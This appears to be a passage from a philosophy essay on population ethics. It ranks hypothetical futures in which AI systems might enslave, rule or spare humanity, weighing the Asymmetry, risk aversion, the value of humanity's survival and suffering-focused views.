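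The world in which the gamble fails is still worse than the one in which your child has 0. Roberts thinks the settled planet is likewise worse than the empty one, because some people there are "forced into existence for the benefit of their happier and more multitudinous brethren". She calls this "exactly the right way to rank the relevant worlds". Her ranking follows from a principle that applies when everyone in the smaller population also exists in the larger one. If the larger world is worse for somebody in it, and the smaller world isn't worse for anybody in it, the larger world is worse. By this principle, Mixed is worse than Empty, because Mixed is worse for C and Empty isn't worse for the existing person.

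Mogensen uses greedy neutrality to deny that a mostly good future is worse than extinction. Roberts doesn't need greedy neutrality, because she accepts the ranking but denies that it determines what we should do. But her argument supports only the claim that continuing humanity is permissible. Choosing Empty is also permissible and, on her ranking, leads to the better outcome.

### Does the comparison with a child hold?

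When you gamble on your child, you don't know whether the outcome will be better or worse than doing nothing. The settlers know that theirs will almost certainly be worse, because some of them will be miserable and, on Roberts's ranking, one miserable person is enough to make the settled world worse than the empty one. Roberts suggests that probabilities often break the connection between judging choices and ranking outcomes. In the settlers' case, though, the uncertainty is about who will suffer, and there is hardly any about the ranking. Anyone who thinks we shouldn't knowingly bring about the worse of two worlds without some compensating reason still has a complaint about the settlement.

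We can also ask who has the good prospects. Before the settlers choose, the people who would live on the planet don't exist, and any particular possible person is very unlikely ever to exist. That alone isn't a difficulty, because we can still tell whether the gamble is good for her. If we count non-existence as 0, someone with a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing, and a probably good life if she does, has a tiny but positive expected welfare.

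The question becomes harder when both options involve a chance of creating someone. Thomas considers a rule that judges each option by how well the person would fare if she existed. Suppose one option creates Eve for certain with welfare −10, and the other creates her with welfare −11 only if a coin lands on its edge. The rule favors the first option because −10 is better for her than −11, so following it would guarantee her a miserable life to avoid a tiny chance of a slightly worse one.

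A more serious problem for Roberts is that a person's prospects depend on how we describe her. As far as the settlers know, the woman who will grow from embryo 12 on their ship has a 90% chance of a good life. The person who will have the worst life on the planet has no chance of a good one. These may be the same woman, so whether every settler has a good prospect depends on which description we use. Thomas, following the philosopher Anna Mahtani, thinks there is no easy way to identify the right one.

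Roberts could say that we should use descriptions the settlers can act on, such as the number on an embryo. But suppose a genetic test shows that embryo 12 will certainly develop a painful disease that makes life not worth living, and the settlers can't remove it without abandoning the settlement. Every embryo had a good prospect before the test, but embryo 12 now has a terrible one, so Roberts's argument no longer covers the settlement, even though the same people will have the same lives. This would give the settlers a reason not to run the test, which is hard to accept.

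Thomas's theories avoid this problem because they allow the other settlers' happiness to offset the misery of the woman from embryo 12. Roberts wants to permit the settlement without that kind of trade-off between people. But if Thomas's principles are right, anyone who allows the gamble on one person must also allow Mixed when everyone knows that C is the one who will suffer. To avoid this, Roberts would have to reject one of the principles, most naturally Statewise Supervenience, and explain why it matters that nobody knows who the victim will be.

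### What can we say to the person who suffers?

Suppose the settlement goes ahead and C has a miserable life. We can tell her that she had an excellent chance of a good one. A parent whose gamble failed could say the same, and could add that doing nothing would have left the child with a welfare of 0. Roberts suspects that it would have been wrong not to take that gamble. We can't add anything like this for C, because on Roberts's view we could have left her out of existence without doing anything wrong, and she would have had nothing to complain about. Her good prospects show that we weren't reckless about her interests, but they don't explain why we took the risk.

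The problem with this objection is that it also applies to every child who turns out to be miserable. If a million couples each have a child with a one-in-10,000 chance of a life not worth living, about a hundred of the children will have such lives. If C's complaint shows that the settlement was wrong, the hundred children's complaints seem to show that their parents acted wrongly too, which brings back the ban on creating Eve.

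So anyone who thinks ordinary parenthood is permissible, even setting aside what parents get from it, has to accept that a good prospect can sometimes justify creating someone who turns out to be miserable. The size of the risk could still matter. It could also matter that a single choice to continue humanity makes it certain that some people will be miserable, whereas each couple can reasonably expect their own child to be fine. But a government that decided for all million couples at once would produce the same hundred miserable children, and it's hard to see why the couples would be permitted to have them but the government wouldn't be permitted to make the same decision for them.

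### Separate risks and a shared one

The couples' risks are independent of one another, as the settlers' risks of disease might be. Under advanced AI, though, a single event, such as humans keeping or losing control of the most powerful systems, might determine whether everyone lives in Free or everyone lives in Captive.

Suppose we can create a million people. Each has a 90% chance of a welfare level of 8 and a 10% chance of −5, so each has an expected welfare of 7.2 − 0.5 = 6.7. Each person's outcome can be independent of the others', or a single event can decide the outcome for everyone.

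| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare of each person | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Expected number of miserable people | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that nobody is miserable | Practically none | 90% |
| Chance that everybody is miserable | Practically none | 10% |

Each person's prospects are the same in both cases, so Personwise Supervenience requires us to treat the cases alike. On Thomas's theories, we may create the million people in either case, but minimising expected harm forbids it in both. Roberts's argument for the settlement also covers both cases, because it applies to people one at a time.

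Her ranking of outcomes does distinguish separate risks from a shared one. With separate risks, the populated world is almost certain to be worse than the empty one. With a shared risk, there is a 90% chance that nobody is miserable, and then the two worlds are equally good on her view, as Free and Empty were. So the shared risk is, unexpectedly, closer to the gamble on your own child, where you don't know whether the result will be worse.

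With separate risks, 900,000 people would have good lives, and someone who believes in offsetting can say these make up for the misery of the people enslaved. But if the shared gamble fails, everybody is enslaved, and the only good lives are ones that might have existed. Thomas's theories let those possible lives offset the captives' misery, since they add up welfare in expectation.

It isn't obvious that this makes the shared risk worse. The majority in Mixed live well in an economy that makes the minority miserable through overwork, and many people would find that more objectionable than a misfortune that strikes everyone equally. Thomas points out that some egalitarians care about how people's fortunes are correlated and would therefore reject Personwise Supervenience. They could prefer the shared risk because everybody ends up equally well off. Someone who wants above all to avoid a wholly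 captive world would also reject the principle, but would prefer Mixed.

The Expectational Asymmetry also permits much larger risks than 10%. With welfare levels of 8 and −5, each person's expected welfare stays above zero until the chance of captivity reaches 8/13, or about 62%, so the principle would permit us to create the million people even with a 60% chance that all of them would be enslaved. This should worry anyone who likes the argument from good prospects. Part of the answer is that −5 may be far too mild for a life of constant misery. At −80, the gamble would be bad even with a 10% chance of captivity, because each person's expected welfare would be 7.2 − 8, which is negative. The rest of the answer would have to be some form of risk aversion.

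### Risk aversion without victims

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that a total utilitarian who is averse to risk can also favour extinction, for reasons unrelated to victims or complaints. Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future. Pettigrew grants them the total view and measures welfare as pleasure minus pain, with one year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure as the unit. He then considers four ways the future could go.

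| Future | Total value | Probability if we do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | Almost 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In the miserable future, ten billion people at a time live in pain for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which reduces the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

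If we simply maximise expected value, donating to the Happy Future Fund is far better than saving a hundred young children from a fatal disease. The donation adds the equivalent of about a billion extraordinarily happy years of life, whereas saving the children would add about 7,000 less happy years.

Pettigrew then replaces expected value with the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. The weight of an outcome is R(the probability of doing at least that well) − R(the probability of doing better). If R(x) = x, the theory gives ordinary expected value. If R(x) = xᵏ with k greater than 1, bad outcomes get more weight than their probability and good ones get less.

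At k = 1.5, the long happy future gets a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 1 in 32 million. The long miserable future gets 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5, or about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future is a hundredth as likely as the happy one but gets almost five times the weight. For values of k above 1.5, Pettigrew finds that donating to the Quiet End Foundation is better than doing nothing, which is better than donating to the Happy Future Fund.

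This is only a moderate aversion to risk. A birdwatcher with this aversion would accept seeing about 35 new species for certain in place of an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

On the total view, Pettigrew's risk-averse utilitarian still ranks the long happy future far above extinction, but risk aversion changes the ranking of the gambles, so they think we should give up our chance of that future. This is the reverse of Roberts's position that the empty world is better but we may avoid it.

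The same theory treats shared risks differently from separate ones. Suppose a million people would each have a 50% chance of a welfare of 8 and a 50% chance of −5. If the risks are separate, total welfare is practically certain to be close to 1.5 million, and a risk-averse total utilitarian would create these people. If a single event determines the outcome for everyone, then at k = 1.5 the gamble is worth about 0.354 × 8 − 0.646 × 5 = −0.4 per person, and she would not create them.

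Pettigrew's result depends heavily on the long happy future being very unlikely. The rule discounts a small chance of a wonderful outcome far more than a large chance. If the happy and miserable futures were both a hundred times more likely, at one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, the happy future would count for about twice as much as the miserable one at k = 1.5, and the rule would favour the Happy Future Fund. In the 90% and 10% gamble above, the same risk aversion lowers the value per person only from 6.7 to 6.1. Whether moderate risk aversion favours extinction therefore depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate with much confidence.

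It also matters whose attitude to risk we use. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together on a dangerous slope. Five would go on to the summit and three would turn back, although all eight agree on how good and how likely each outcome is. Their leader can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. If that is right, the case for hastening extinction applies even to donors who don't mind risk.

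Turning back leaves all eight climbers alive and uninjured, but if humanity ended quietly, most of the people whose caution we are respecting would never exist. Pettigrew acknowledges that it is difficult to combine people's attitudes to risk when who exists depends on the outcome. He expects many readers to think his conclusion refutes the longtermist's account of value, or consequentialism, and he remains agnostic about which lesson to draw.

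## What reasons to prefer human survival remain?

The arguments about uncertainty show at most that continuing humanity is permissible. Under Thomas's and Roberts's theories, a government that chose Empty over Free would do nothing wrong, as long as nobody already alive was worse off as a result. Many people would think it had made a terrible mistake. Defenders of the Asymmetry who agree with them need a reason to want humanity to survive that doesn't come from the happiness of A, B and C.

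### Humanity as something worth keeping

Frick defends the Asymmetry but thinks we still have a reason to care about human survival, because humanity itself is valuable. As Mogensen explains the view, our species is valuable for its own sake because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and responding properly to anything valuable includes caring that it continues to exist. People who love tigers want the species to survive, but they don't want as many tigers as possible. Similarly, Frick's view gives us a reason to prefer Free to Empty, but no reason to prefer a version of Free with a fourth happy person.

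Frick's view is a form of what the philosopher G. A. Cohen called conservatism, a bias towards keeping the valuable things we have even when we could replace them with something better. A conservative in this sense would object to replacing humanity with artificial minds, even if those minds would live better lives than ours. But it isn't obvious what would have to survive for humanity to survive. Finneron-Burns (2024) observes in *‘Humanity’* that people often talk as if humanity were something like a corporation, separate from the human beings who make it up. If they mean our shared culture and institutions, the captives a machine raises for forced labour may not keep humanity going, even though they are human.

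*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) discusses two similar proposals. Samuel Scheffler argued in 2018 that the value of humanity gives us reason to extend the chain of generations under conditions that allow people to flourish. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argued in 2020 that letting humanity die out would wrong past people who made great sacrifices for later generations, because those sacrifices will have been worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living. Kaczmarek and Beard's proposal should appeal to victim-based theorists because it identifies people with a complaint about Empty, although they are all dead.

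None of these proposals favours Captive over Empty. Frick wants humanity to flourish and sees much less point in ensuring that it "grimly soldiers on". He also thinks lives not worth living would probably outweigh or cancel our reason to keep humanity going.

It is harder to say whether these reasons favour Subordinate. Its people have lives worth living, which meets Kaczmarek and Beard's condition as stated. But soldiers who died to free their country might not think their sacrifice worthwhile if their descendants lived comfortably under rulers they could never remove. Scheffler's condition seems to exclude Subordinate too, unless people can flourish with no say in anything important. Fanciullo notes that it is unclear what counts as flourishing on Frick's view. He assumes Frick's reason would still apply to lives barely worth living, in which case it favours Subordinate.

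Mogensen thinks the conservative case for survival is weaker than its defenders claim. Apart from the problem of greedy neutrality, he doubts that conservatism could favour survival if the future would contain so much suffering that a total utilitarian would choose extinction. Cohen wanted to conserve only what is valuable on the whole, so he saw no reason to conserve an unjust social arrangement even if it had something good about it. Mogensen thinks a future with that much suffering would be strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole either.

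That inference is more convincing when humans cause the misery. In Captive, a machine enslaves people who have done nothing to deserve it, and their suffering is no evidence of whether they are worth conserving. A conservative could say that humanity is as valuable as ever in Captive, but that its survival there isn't worth the pain.

Mogensen's other doubts concern what humans have already done. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Over the last 500 years, human activity has raised extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians to at least the level of the five great mass extinctions. Anyone who wants to conserve valuable things has reason to conserve those species, and therefore to be wary of humans, who are destroying them.

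### How much suffering can it outweigh?

Conservatives who admit that suffering can outweigh the value of humanity have to say how much suffering it takes, and Fanciullo argues that they can't give a principled answer. He assumes they would rank extinction above a future in which every life is just short of worth living, but below one in which every life is barely worth living. We can turn the first future into the second by changing one life at a time, so the ranking has to change at some point.

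Suppose the future contains 1,000 people, each with a welfare of either 1 or −1. If there are 500 of each, total welfare is zero, so any additional value in human survival should make this future better than extinction. If one of the good lives were bad instead, the total would be −2. If this future is then no longer better than extinction, the value of humanity is hardly more than the difference one mediocre life can make. If it is still better, we need to know how many more lives must be bad before it stops being better. If survival is worth 100 points, that point comes at 450 good lives and 550 bad ones, but Fanciullo sees no justification for choosing 100 over 10 or 300.

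Conservatives could reply that survival and welfare are too different to compare precisely. Fanciullo cites Parfit, who thought that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and that one more paper from Einstein wouldn't have changed this. Similarly, a future with 499 good lives and 501 bad ones might be neither better nor worse than extinction. But a future with 1,000 bad lives is worse, so we still need to know at what point futures become worse than extinction. The only principled point Fanciullo can think of is when no good lives remain. He rejects this because one barely good life among so many bad ones shouldn't change the verdict.

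Fanciullo concedes that the line may exist even though we can't locate it, and that he hasn't shown these views to be false. These concessions weaken his argument considerably. Nobody can say exactly how much suffering it would be worth enduring to save a great painting, but few people conclude from this that paintings are worthless. His own preferred view, on which only welfare counts, looks precise because it assumes that one point of misery exactly cancels one point of happiness. Someone who counts only welfare but gives misery more weight than happiness also has to say how much more.

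Victim-based theorists have a further problem if they think happy lives can't cancel miserable ones. In Holtug's example, one person in 100,000 is miserable. If ten billion people are born each century, 100,000 of them will have miserable lives. If the value of humanity is a fixed amount, a long enough future will contain enough misery to outweigh it, and we should hope humanity ends before then. If the value increases with every century humanity lasts, the result depends on whether it increases faster than the misery.

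### Successors for our own projects

Scheffler has also argued that people alive today need successors. In *Death and the Afterlife* (Boston Review), he grants that many of us are terrified of dying, but thinks the survival of humanity matters more to us in one respect. If we learned that humanity was about to disappear, it would be much harder for us to care about anything else. According to Handfield's *A good exit*, James Lenman had earlier compared the prospect of extinction to finding out that you are infertile after planning to have children. Much of what we do is fully successful only if later generations carry it on.

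If humanity's end would make the last generation's lives go worse, that generation has a complaint about Empty. Unlike Frick's argument, this one adds no new kind of value to a victim-based theory. The five futures leave out this complaint because the existing person stays at 10 in all of them.

Handfield points out that extinction is inevitable because the universe will eventually become too cold for life. Some generation has to be the last, and Lenman thought that, considered impersonally, it makes no obvious difference which one. But each potential last generation still has a reason to delay extinction, because being last would be a loss to it. If it has children, they may suffer that loss instead, but they wouldn't otherwise have existed. Reasons based on effects on particular people therefore always favour going on.

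Handfield also says that these reasons are insensitive to the suffering of the people we create. They give little support to Captive, because people doing forced labour are unlikely to be carrying on our research or our traditions. Mixed is more troubling, because A and B could continue everything the present generation cares about while the economy works C until her life is wretched. The present generation would therefore have nearly as much reason to want Mixed as to want Free, and C could complain that she was made miserable for the sake of other people's projects. Handfield expects our descendants will eventually face a conflict, possibly a tragic one, between their attachment to these projects and an impartial duty to bring the species to an end.

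### Do extinction cases test the Asymmetry?

People's horror at Holtug's conclusion may have little to do with lost happiness if they care about extinction for the reasons Frick and Scheffler give. Meacham used this point to defend the Asymmetry, and Knutsson (2015) developed it. Holtug meant to compare futures that differ only in people's welfare, but it is hard to imagine the end of humanity without thinking of the knowledge, traditions and art that would end with it.

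Knutsson illustrates the problem with a deliberately bad test. A small group of people are the last speakers of an ancient language and protect the most beautiful place on Earth. If they have no children, the language will disappear and the place will be destroyed. Most of us would want them to have children, but this is no evidence that happy lives make the world better. Knutsson thinks Holtug's case has the same fault, though less obviously. A reader who finds extinction worse may be rejecting Holtug's assumption that only welfare matters, rather than the Asymmetry.

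Meacham proposed a case in which a deity can create one of two worlds, both full of well-off people who will have descendants forever. One world contains two additional people, one extremely happy and the other with a life that falls just short of being worth living. Meacham's theory implies that the deity should create the world without these two people. Without extinction in the example, Meacham no longer finds this verdict wrong.

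Knutsson adds two more cases. The first compares humanity dying out now with humanity dying out ten generations later, with everyone having a good life in both outcomes. He cites the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström, who thought it made no great difference whether ten or a hundred happy generations came before the end. Knutsson admits that this case may still raise considerations about traditions and the survival of the species. The second case compares generations of 100 people with generations of 200, with humanity ending at the same time in both outcomes.

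This is a good reply to anyone who treats the badness of extinction as a simple refutation of the Asymmetry. But the cleaner cases have their own distortions. Meacham's worlds already contain endless happy people, and two more may seem unimportant for the same reason a small pay rise seems unimportant to a billionaire. Someone could agree with him about this comparison and still think that the first happy lives in an otherwise empty world matter a great deal. Because the comparison leaves out extinction, it can't test that view.

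A better test would be whether we have reason to populate a barren planet with happy people who will never have any contact with us, rather than leave it empty. No language or species disappears either way. Pummer, who sees strong reason to create happy lives, would want us to populate it, while Narveson's view would permit either choice. Leaving culture and loss out of the comparison therefore weakens the extinction objection, but it doesn't settle whether the absence of happiness matters.

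If culture and the survival of the species really matter, defenders of the reply have to weigh them against misery, which is the difficulty Fanciullo raised. If they don't, Holtug's conclusion stands, and the reply only explains why we find it hard to accept.

### A weaker reason to create happy people

Another option is a hybrid view, on which we have strong reasons to help people who will exist whatever we do, and weaker reasons to create new happy people. On this view, having another baby doesn't make up for letting a child drown, but Free is still better than Empty.

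If the happiness of new people counts for a tenth of its full amount but their misery counts in full, the hybrid view gives these results.

| Future | Happiness of new people, at one tenth | Misery of new people | Compared with Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | 0 | −15 | Worse by 15 |
| Mixed | 1.6 | −5 | Worse by 3.4 |
| Subordinate | 0.6 | 0 | Better by 0.6 |
| Free | 2.4 | 0 | Better by 2.4 |

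Mixed is better than Empty only if new happiness gets more than 5/16, or about 31%, of its full weight. Defenders of the view must choose a weight before they can rank Mixed.

Roberts calls this the two-tier view and complains that its defenders tend not to state the exchange rate. She thinks that if you are holding a bobcat kitten that will suffer unless you rescue it, creating twenty or even forty happy kittens wouldn't make up for abandoning it, as in her example of the two-year-old.

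Her demand for a number is reasonable, since the ranking of Mixed depends on it, but an unknown exchange rate needn't be zero. A hybrid theorist can also explain the refusal to trade by saying that you owe something to the kitten in your hands regardless of the totals, just as many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five.

These reasons can also be strong despite a low weight when the numbers are large. If we count Thomas's 10²⁰ flourishing lives at one thousandth of their value, they are still worth as much as 10¹⁷ lives at full value. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of securing them would outweigh the lives of everyone now alive. Roberts worries about results like this, where we may make everybody much worse off for a tiny chance that humanity will last forever.

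McMahan ends his paper on extinction with a dilemma, which Roberts quotes. If the reason to create a well-off person is relatively weak, so is the reason to create a better-off person instead of a less well-off one, and avoiding extinction matters less than many of us believe. If the reason is much stronger, it explains why extinction is so bad, but it also means we are far more often obliged to have children than most people would accept.

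The problem with a strong reason to create happy people is less serious than it looks, because such a reason needn't become a duty to bear them. We don't require strangers to donate a kidney, even though the life of someone with kidney failure matters as much as anyone else's, and pregnancy demands at least as much of a woman's body. This defends the people in Empty who choose not to have children, but not someone who ends humanity with an engineered virus or an AI system, because stopping that person doesn't force anyone to become pregnant.

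Large numbers help to make a weak reason to have children more plausible, because the reason could be slight for each couple and still make extinction matter enormously. Suppose a child would have a welfare of 8 and this counts at a tenth. The reason to have her is then worth 0.8, so a parent who would lose 1 point by having her has no duty to do so. For a billion such children, the reasons add up to 800 million points.

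McMahan's point about better-off people is harder to answer. Suppose different people would exist in Subordinate and Free. On the hybrid view, the 18-point difference between the two futures then counts as only 1.8, so the view would favour Subordinate if keeping control of AI systems made the existing person 2 points worse off. If the same three people existed in both futures, it would be natural to count all 18 points, since these people would exist either way. With enough future people, even a tenth of the difference would outweigh the existing person's loss, but it is strange for the difference to count for so much less merely because the people aren't the same.

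### Must we sometimes create happy people?

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that neutrality about happy people is false as a claim about what we may choose, rather than as a claim about which outcomes are better. He begins with a choice between creating Amy at wellbeing level 1 and creating Bobby at level 100. Narrow views allow us to choose either, and wide views require us to create Bobby.

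Thornley argues against narrow views by adding the option of creating both Amy and Bobby, each with wellbeing 10. Three verdicts are then possible, and he finds each implausible.

- If we may still create Amy alone at 1, we may choose an option when another is better for her, creates only one additional person, who has a good life, and makes everyone equally well off.
- If we may create both, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to create Amy with a mediocre life. Even the total view forbids this, because total welfare would be 20 instead of 100.
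- If we may only create Bobby alone, adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Thornley illustrates the last verdict with a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chooses apple pie over blueberry. When the waiter says there is also cherry, Morgenbesser replies that in that case he'll have the blueberry.

If we apply the rules of the earlier theories to this case, they divide among the three verdicts.

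| Theory | What we may choose |
|---|---|
| Harm-minimisation view | Bobby alone |
| Beatpath rule, in a narrow version | Bobby alone |
| McDermott's revised theory | Amy alone or Bobby alone |
| Horton's theory | Amy alone or Bobby alone |
| Podgorski's theory | Bobby alone or both |

Defenders of narrow views will most likely accept that only Bobby may be created, and explain that leaving Amy at 1 harms her once she could have had 10. Thornley objects that creating Bobby instead does nothing for Amy, who then never exists. The requirement can't be for Bobby's sake either, because narrow views didn't require us to create him when the only alternative was Amy at 1. The harm-minimisation view has the same defect in Ross's case. Someone who could accept it there can accept it here, but it is a real weakness.

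Wide views avoid this problem because they require us to create Bobby from the start. Thornley's argument against them uses two levers. If we pull the left lever, we create Amy at 1, and if we pull the right one, we decline to create Bobby at 100. We decide about the left lever first.

1. Suppose someone ties the levers together, so that we have to pull both or neither. We are choosing between Amy and Bobby, and on a wide view it is wrong to pull both.
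2. Tying the levers shouldn't make a moral difference. So it is also wrong to pull both when they are separate, which means that if we have already pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
3. Past choices shouldn't make a difference either. So it is wrong to pull the right lever even if we never pulled the left one.
4. Pulling the right lever is declining to create Bobby. So we are required to create him, which contradicts neutrality.

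Thornley credits Olle Risberg with an objection to step 2. When the levers are separate, we can also create both people or neither, and these extra options might make it permissible to create only Amy. Thornley answers that it would then be permissible to create only Amy whenever all four options were available. This is a serious drawback for a wide view, because many parents who could have a worse-off child now or a better-off child later could also have both or neither.

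A defender could instead reject step 3. Some philosophers think we should adopt a permissible plan and stick to it, even when it requires something that would otherwise be optional. Having created Amy might then commit us to creating Bobby. Thornley allows that plans can matter in other cases but asks for whose sake they would matter here. Amy is already alive, and nothing we decide about Bobby will affect her. If we have to create him for his own sake, or for nobody's, that reason would apply equally if Amy had never existed.

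The consequences for ordinary parents are also odd. Suppose a friend asks whether she may have a child who would have a wonderful life. If past choices matter in this way, the answer depends on whether she once declined to have an even happier child. If she did, we have to tell her not to have this one. Thornley's case against wide views seems stronger than his case against narrow ones, because many victim-based theorists already accept that the available options can change what is permissible, but few would want a decision about one child to depend on a decision about another made decades earlier.

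Thornley thinks that if neutrality is false, the happiness of future generations probably gives us an additional reason to reduce the risk of extinction, and that governments should do more about that risk. But his argument doesn't establish how strong this reason is, or whether it applies to every life worth living. Critical-level utilitarians already reject neutrality. With a critical level of 3, they would require us to create Bobby at 100 but still rank Subordinate below Empty.

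## Do suffering-focused views reach the same ranking for the same reason?

Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Someone who holds such a view can rank Empty above Captive because Captive contains more suffering, without asking whether the captives have a complaint about being created. Some of these views also rank Empty above Free, and they differ sharply from victim-based theories on Subordinate and on killing.

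### Counting only suffering

Negative utilitarianism holds that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering in total, and that happiness counts for nothing. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed that we aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Mogensen notes that Popper later rejected this reading of his remarks.

To apply the theory, we must divide each welfare level into happiness and suffering. A life at 8 might contain 10 points of happiness and 2 of suffering, or 20 and 12. Suppose each new life at 8 has 10 and 2, each life in Subordinate has 3 and 1, and each miserable life has no happiness and 5 points of suffering. The existing person has 12 and 2 in every future, so she doesn't affect the comparison. The table also shows a milder view, on which happiness counts but suffering counts four times as much.

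| Future | New people's happiness | New people's suffering | Negative utilitarianism, compared with Empty | Suffering counted fourfold, compared with Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | 0 | 15 | Worse by 15 | Worse by 60 |
| Mixed | 20 | 9 | Worse by 9 | Worse by 16 |
| Subordinate | 9 | 3 | Worse by 3 | Worse by 3 |
| Free | 30 | 6 | Worse by 6 | Better by 6 |

Negative utilitarians rank Empty first, but they also rank Subordinate above Free, because machines keep people comfortable in Subordinate, while people in Free run their own affairs and sometimes get hurt. On the milder view, the ranking depends on how much more suffering counts than happiness. Mixed falls below Empty once suffering counts more than about 2.2 times as much, Subordinate once it counts more than 3 times as much, and Free once it counts more than 5 times as much.

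Mogensen says that few contemporary philosophers take strict negative utilitarianism seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* cites a list, compiled by Simon Knutsson, of academics who have supported it or something close to it. J. W. N. Watkins called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Clark Wolf defended a related principle for population choices. Most of these views are only close to the strict theory, so the list is compatible with Mogensen's claim.

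### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Giving suffering extra weight doesn't avoid what Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A thousand blissful people at 100 have a total welfare of 100,000. A million tortured people at −100 and 100.2 million people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 200,000, so the total view ranks the second population higher. If we multiply the misery by ten, the second population still ranks higher once it has slightly more than a billion people at 1. To rule this out, we would have to say that some suffering is so bad that no amount of mild happiness makes up for it.

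Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives the stronger claim that no happiness of any kind in other people's lives can make up for a large enough number of tortured lives. He doesn't endorse this "threshold" view, but he shows that it follows from premises many people accept. The first is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that enough of these barely bad lives can outweigh any population of happy people. He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are the same in both populations don't affect the comparison.

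1. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million barely bad ones. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million barely bad ones, and ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten thousand trillion. This contradicts the first premise. The same holds for any other number, so one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones.
2. By the second premise, if we add a group of happy people together with enough barely bad lives, we make the world worse.
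3. Now replace all those barely bad lives with one tortured life. By step 1, this is worse still. So adding the happy people and one tortured person makes the world worse, however many happy people there are and however well they live.

If C's life in Mixed is bad enough to count as tortured, Mixed is worse than Empty, even if a trillion people have lives as good as A's and B's. If her life isn't that bad, the threshold view doesn't settle the comparison.

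Some philosophers think this view is supported by Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Some citizens walk away when they learn about her. Leaving does nothing to help the child, so Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with these citizens because the city wrongs her. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's joy doesn't depend on her suffering, but that rescuing her would destroy that joy. In this case, he no longer feels that the joy fails to justify letting her suffering continue.

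The main objection to the threshold view is that it implies it would be better if nobody else were ever born, provided at least one future life is almost certain to fall below the threshold. Mogensen gives two reasons why this objection is less damaging to the threshold view than to negative utilitarianism. First, we could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that we aren't sure anyone will ever experience it. Second, the view ranks outcomes but doesn't determine what we should do, so we might still have other reasons to keep humanity going, such as those Scheffler and Frick describe.

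Even if we deny that all populations are comparable, the remaining premises imply that no amount of happiness can make up for some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. With that many people, the expected number of tortured lives stays below ten billion only if each person's risk of such a life is below one in a billion billion.

The more promising ways to avoid the conclusion reject one of the two main premises. Total utilitarians reject the first, because they think enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. Someone could reject the second by holding that some goods, such as autonomy, matter so much that a life containing them outweighs any number of barely bad lives. On the simplest version of this view, a single life in Free would be better than any number of lives in Subordinate if rule by AI systems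 removed all such goods from people's lives.

*The weight of suffering* is about whole lives. *Pessimism about the Future* defends a similar claim about experiences, that it is not unreasonable to think no amount of good can make up for an hour of severe torture. On that view, one such hour could count against Free even if everyone there had a life worth living.

A natural objection is that a slightly higher voltage can't turn pain that happiness outweighs into pain that nothing outweighs. The paper replies that agony is like baldness, in that we can know one man is bald and another isn't without knowing how many hairs mark the boundary. This shows that we needn't be able to locate the threshold, but the objector's complaint is that crossing it makes such an enormous difference, and nothing as important depends on exactly when a man becomes bald.

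### A desire that nobody has

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, assumes that the value of a world depends only on which preferences people have and whether those preferences are satisfied. He then argues for what he calls antifrustrationism, the view that, other things equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. On this view, creating someone whose desires are all satisfied is no better than creating nobody, and each desire that would go unsatisfied counts against creating a person.

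Captive is therefore far worse than Empty, because the captives want to be free and to stop suffering. Free is also worse than Empty if anyone in it has an unsatisfied desire, as everybody surely would. Subordinate is worse than Empty if its people long to govern themselves, because their frustration counts against creating them. If the machines have raised them to want only food and safety, and they get both, Subordinate is exactly as good as Empty. Critics of antifrustrationism could reasonably object that the machines shouldn't be able to improve their record by suppressing people's desire for freedom.

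Knutsson goes further than Fehige and denies that positive well-being exists. In *The world destruction argument* (2019), he writes that he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral, and that even after great successes he has mainly felt relief. He doesn't claim that people who disagree misremember their lives, and he thinks the dispute may come down to how we choose to describe experiences.

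If he is right, no life in the five futures is above zero. A life without any problems would be at zero, and a life with any suffering would be below it. The total view would then rank outcomes just as negative utilitarianism does, and if nobody else's interests were at stake, the harm-minimisation view would forbid creating anyone who would suffer. Suffering-focused and victim-based theories therefore disagree only if there are lives in which happiness makes up for suffering.

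### Whose suffering counts, and why?

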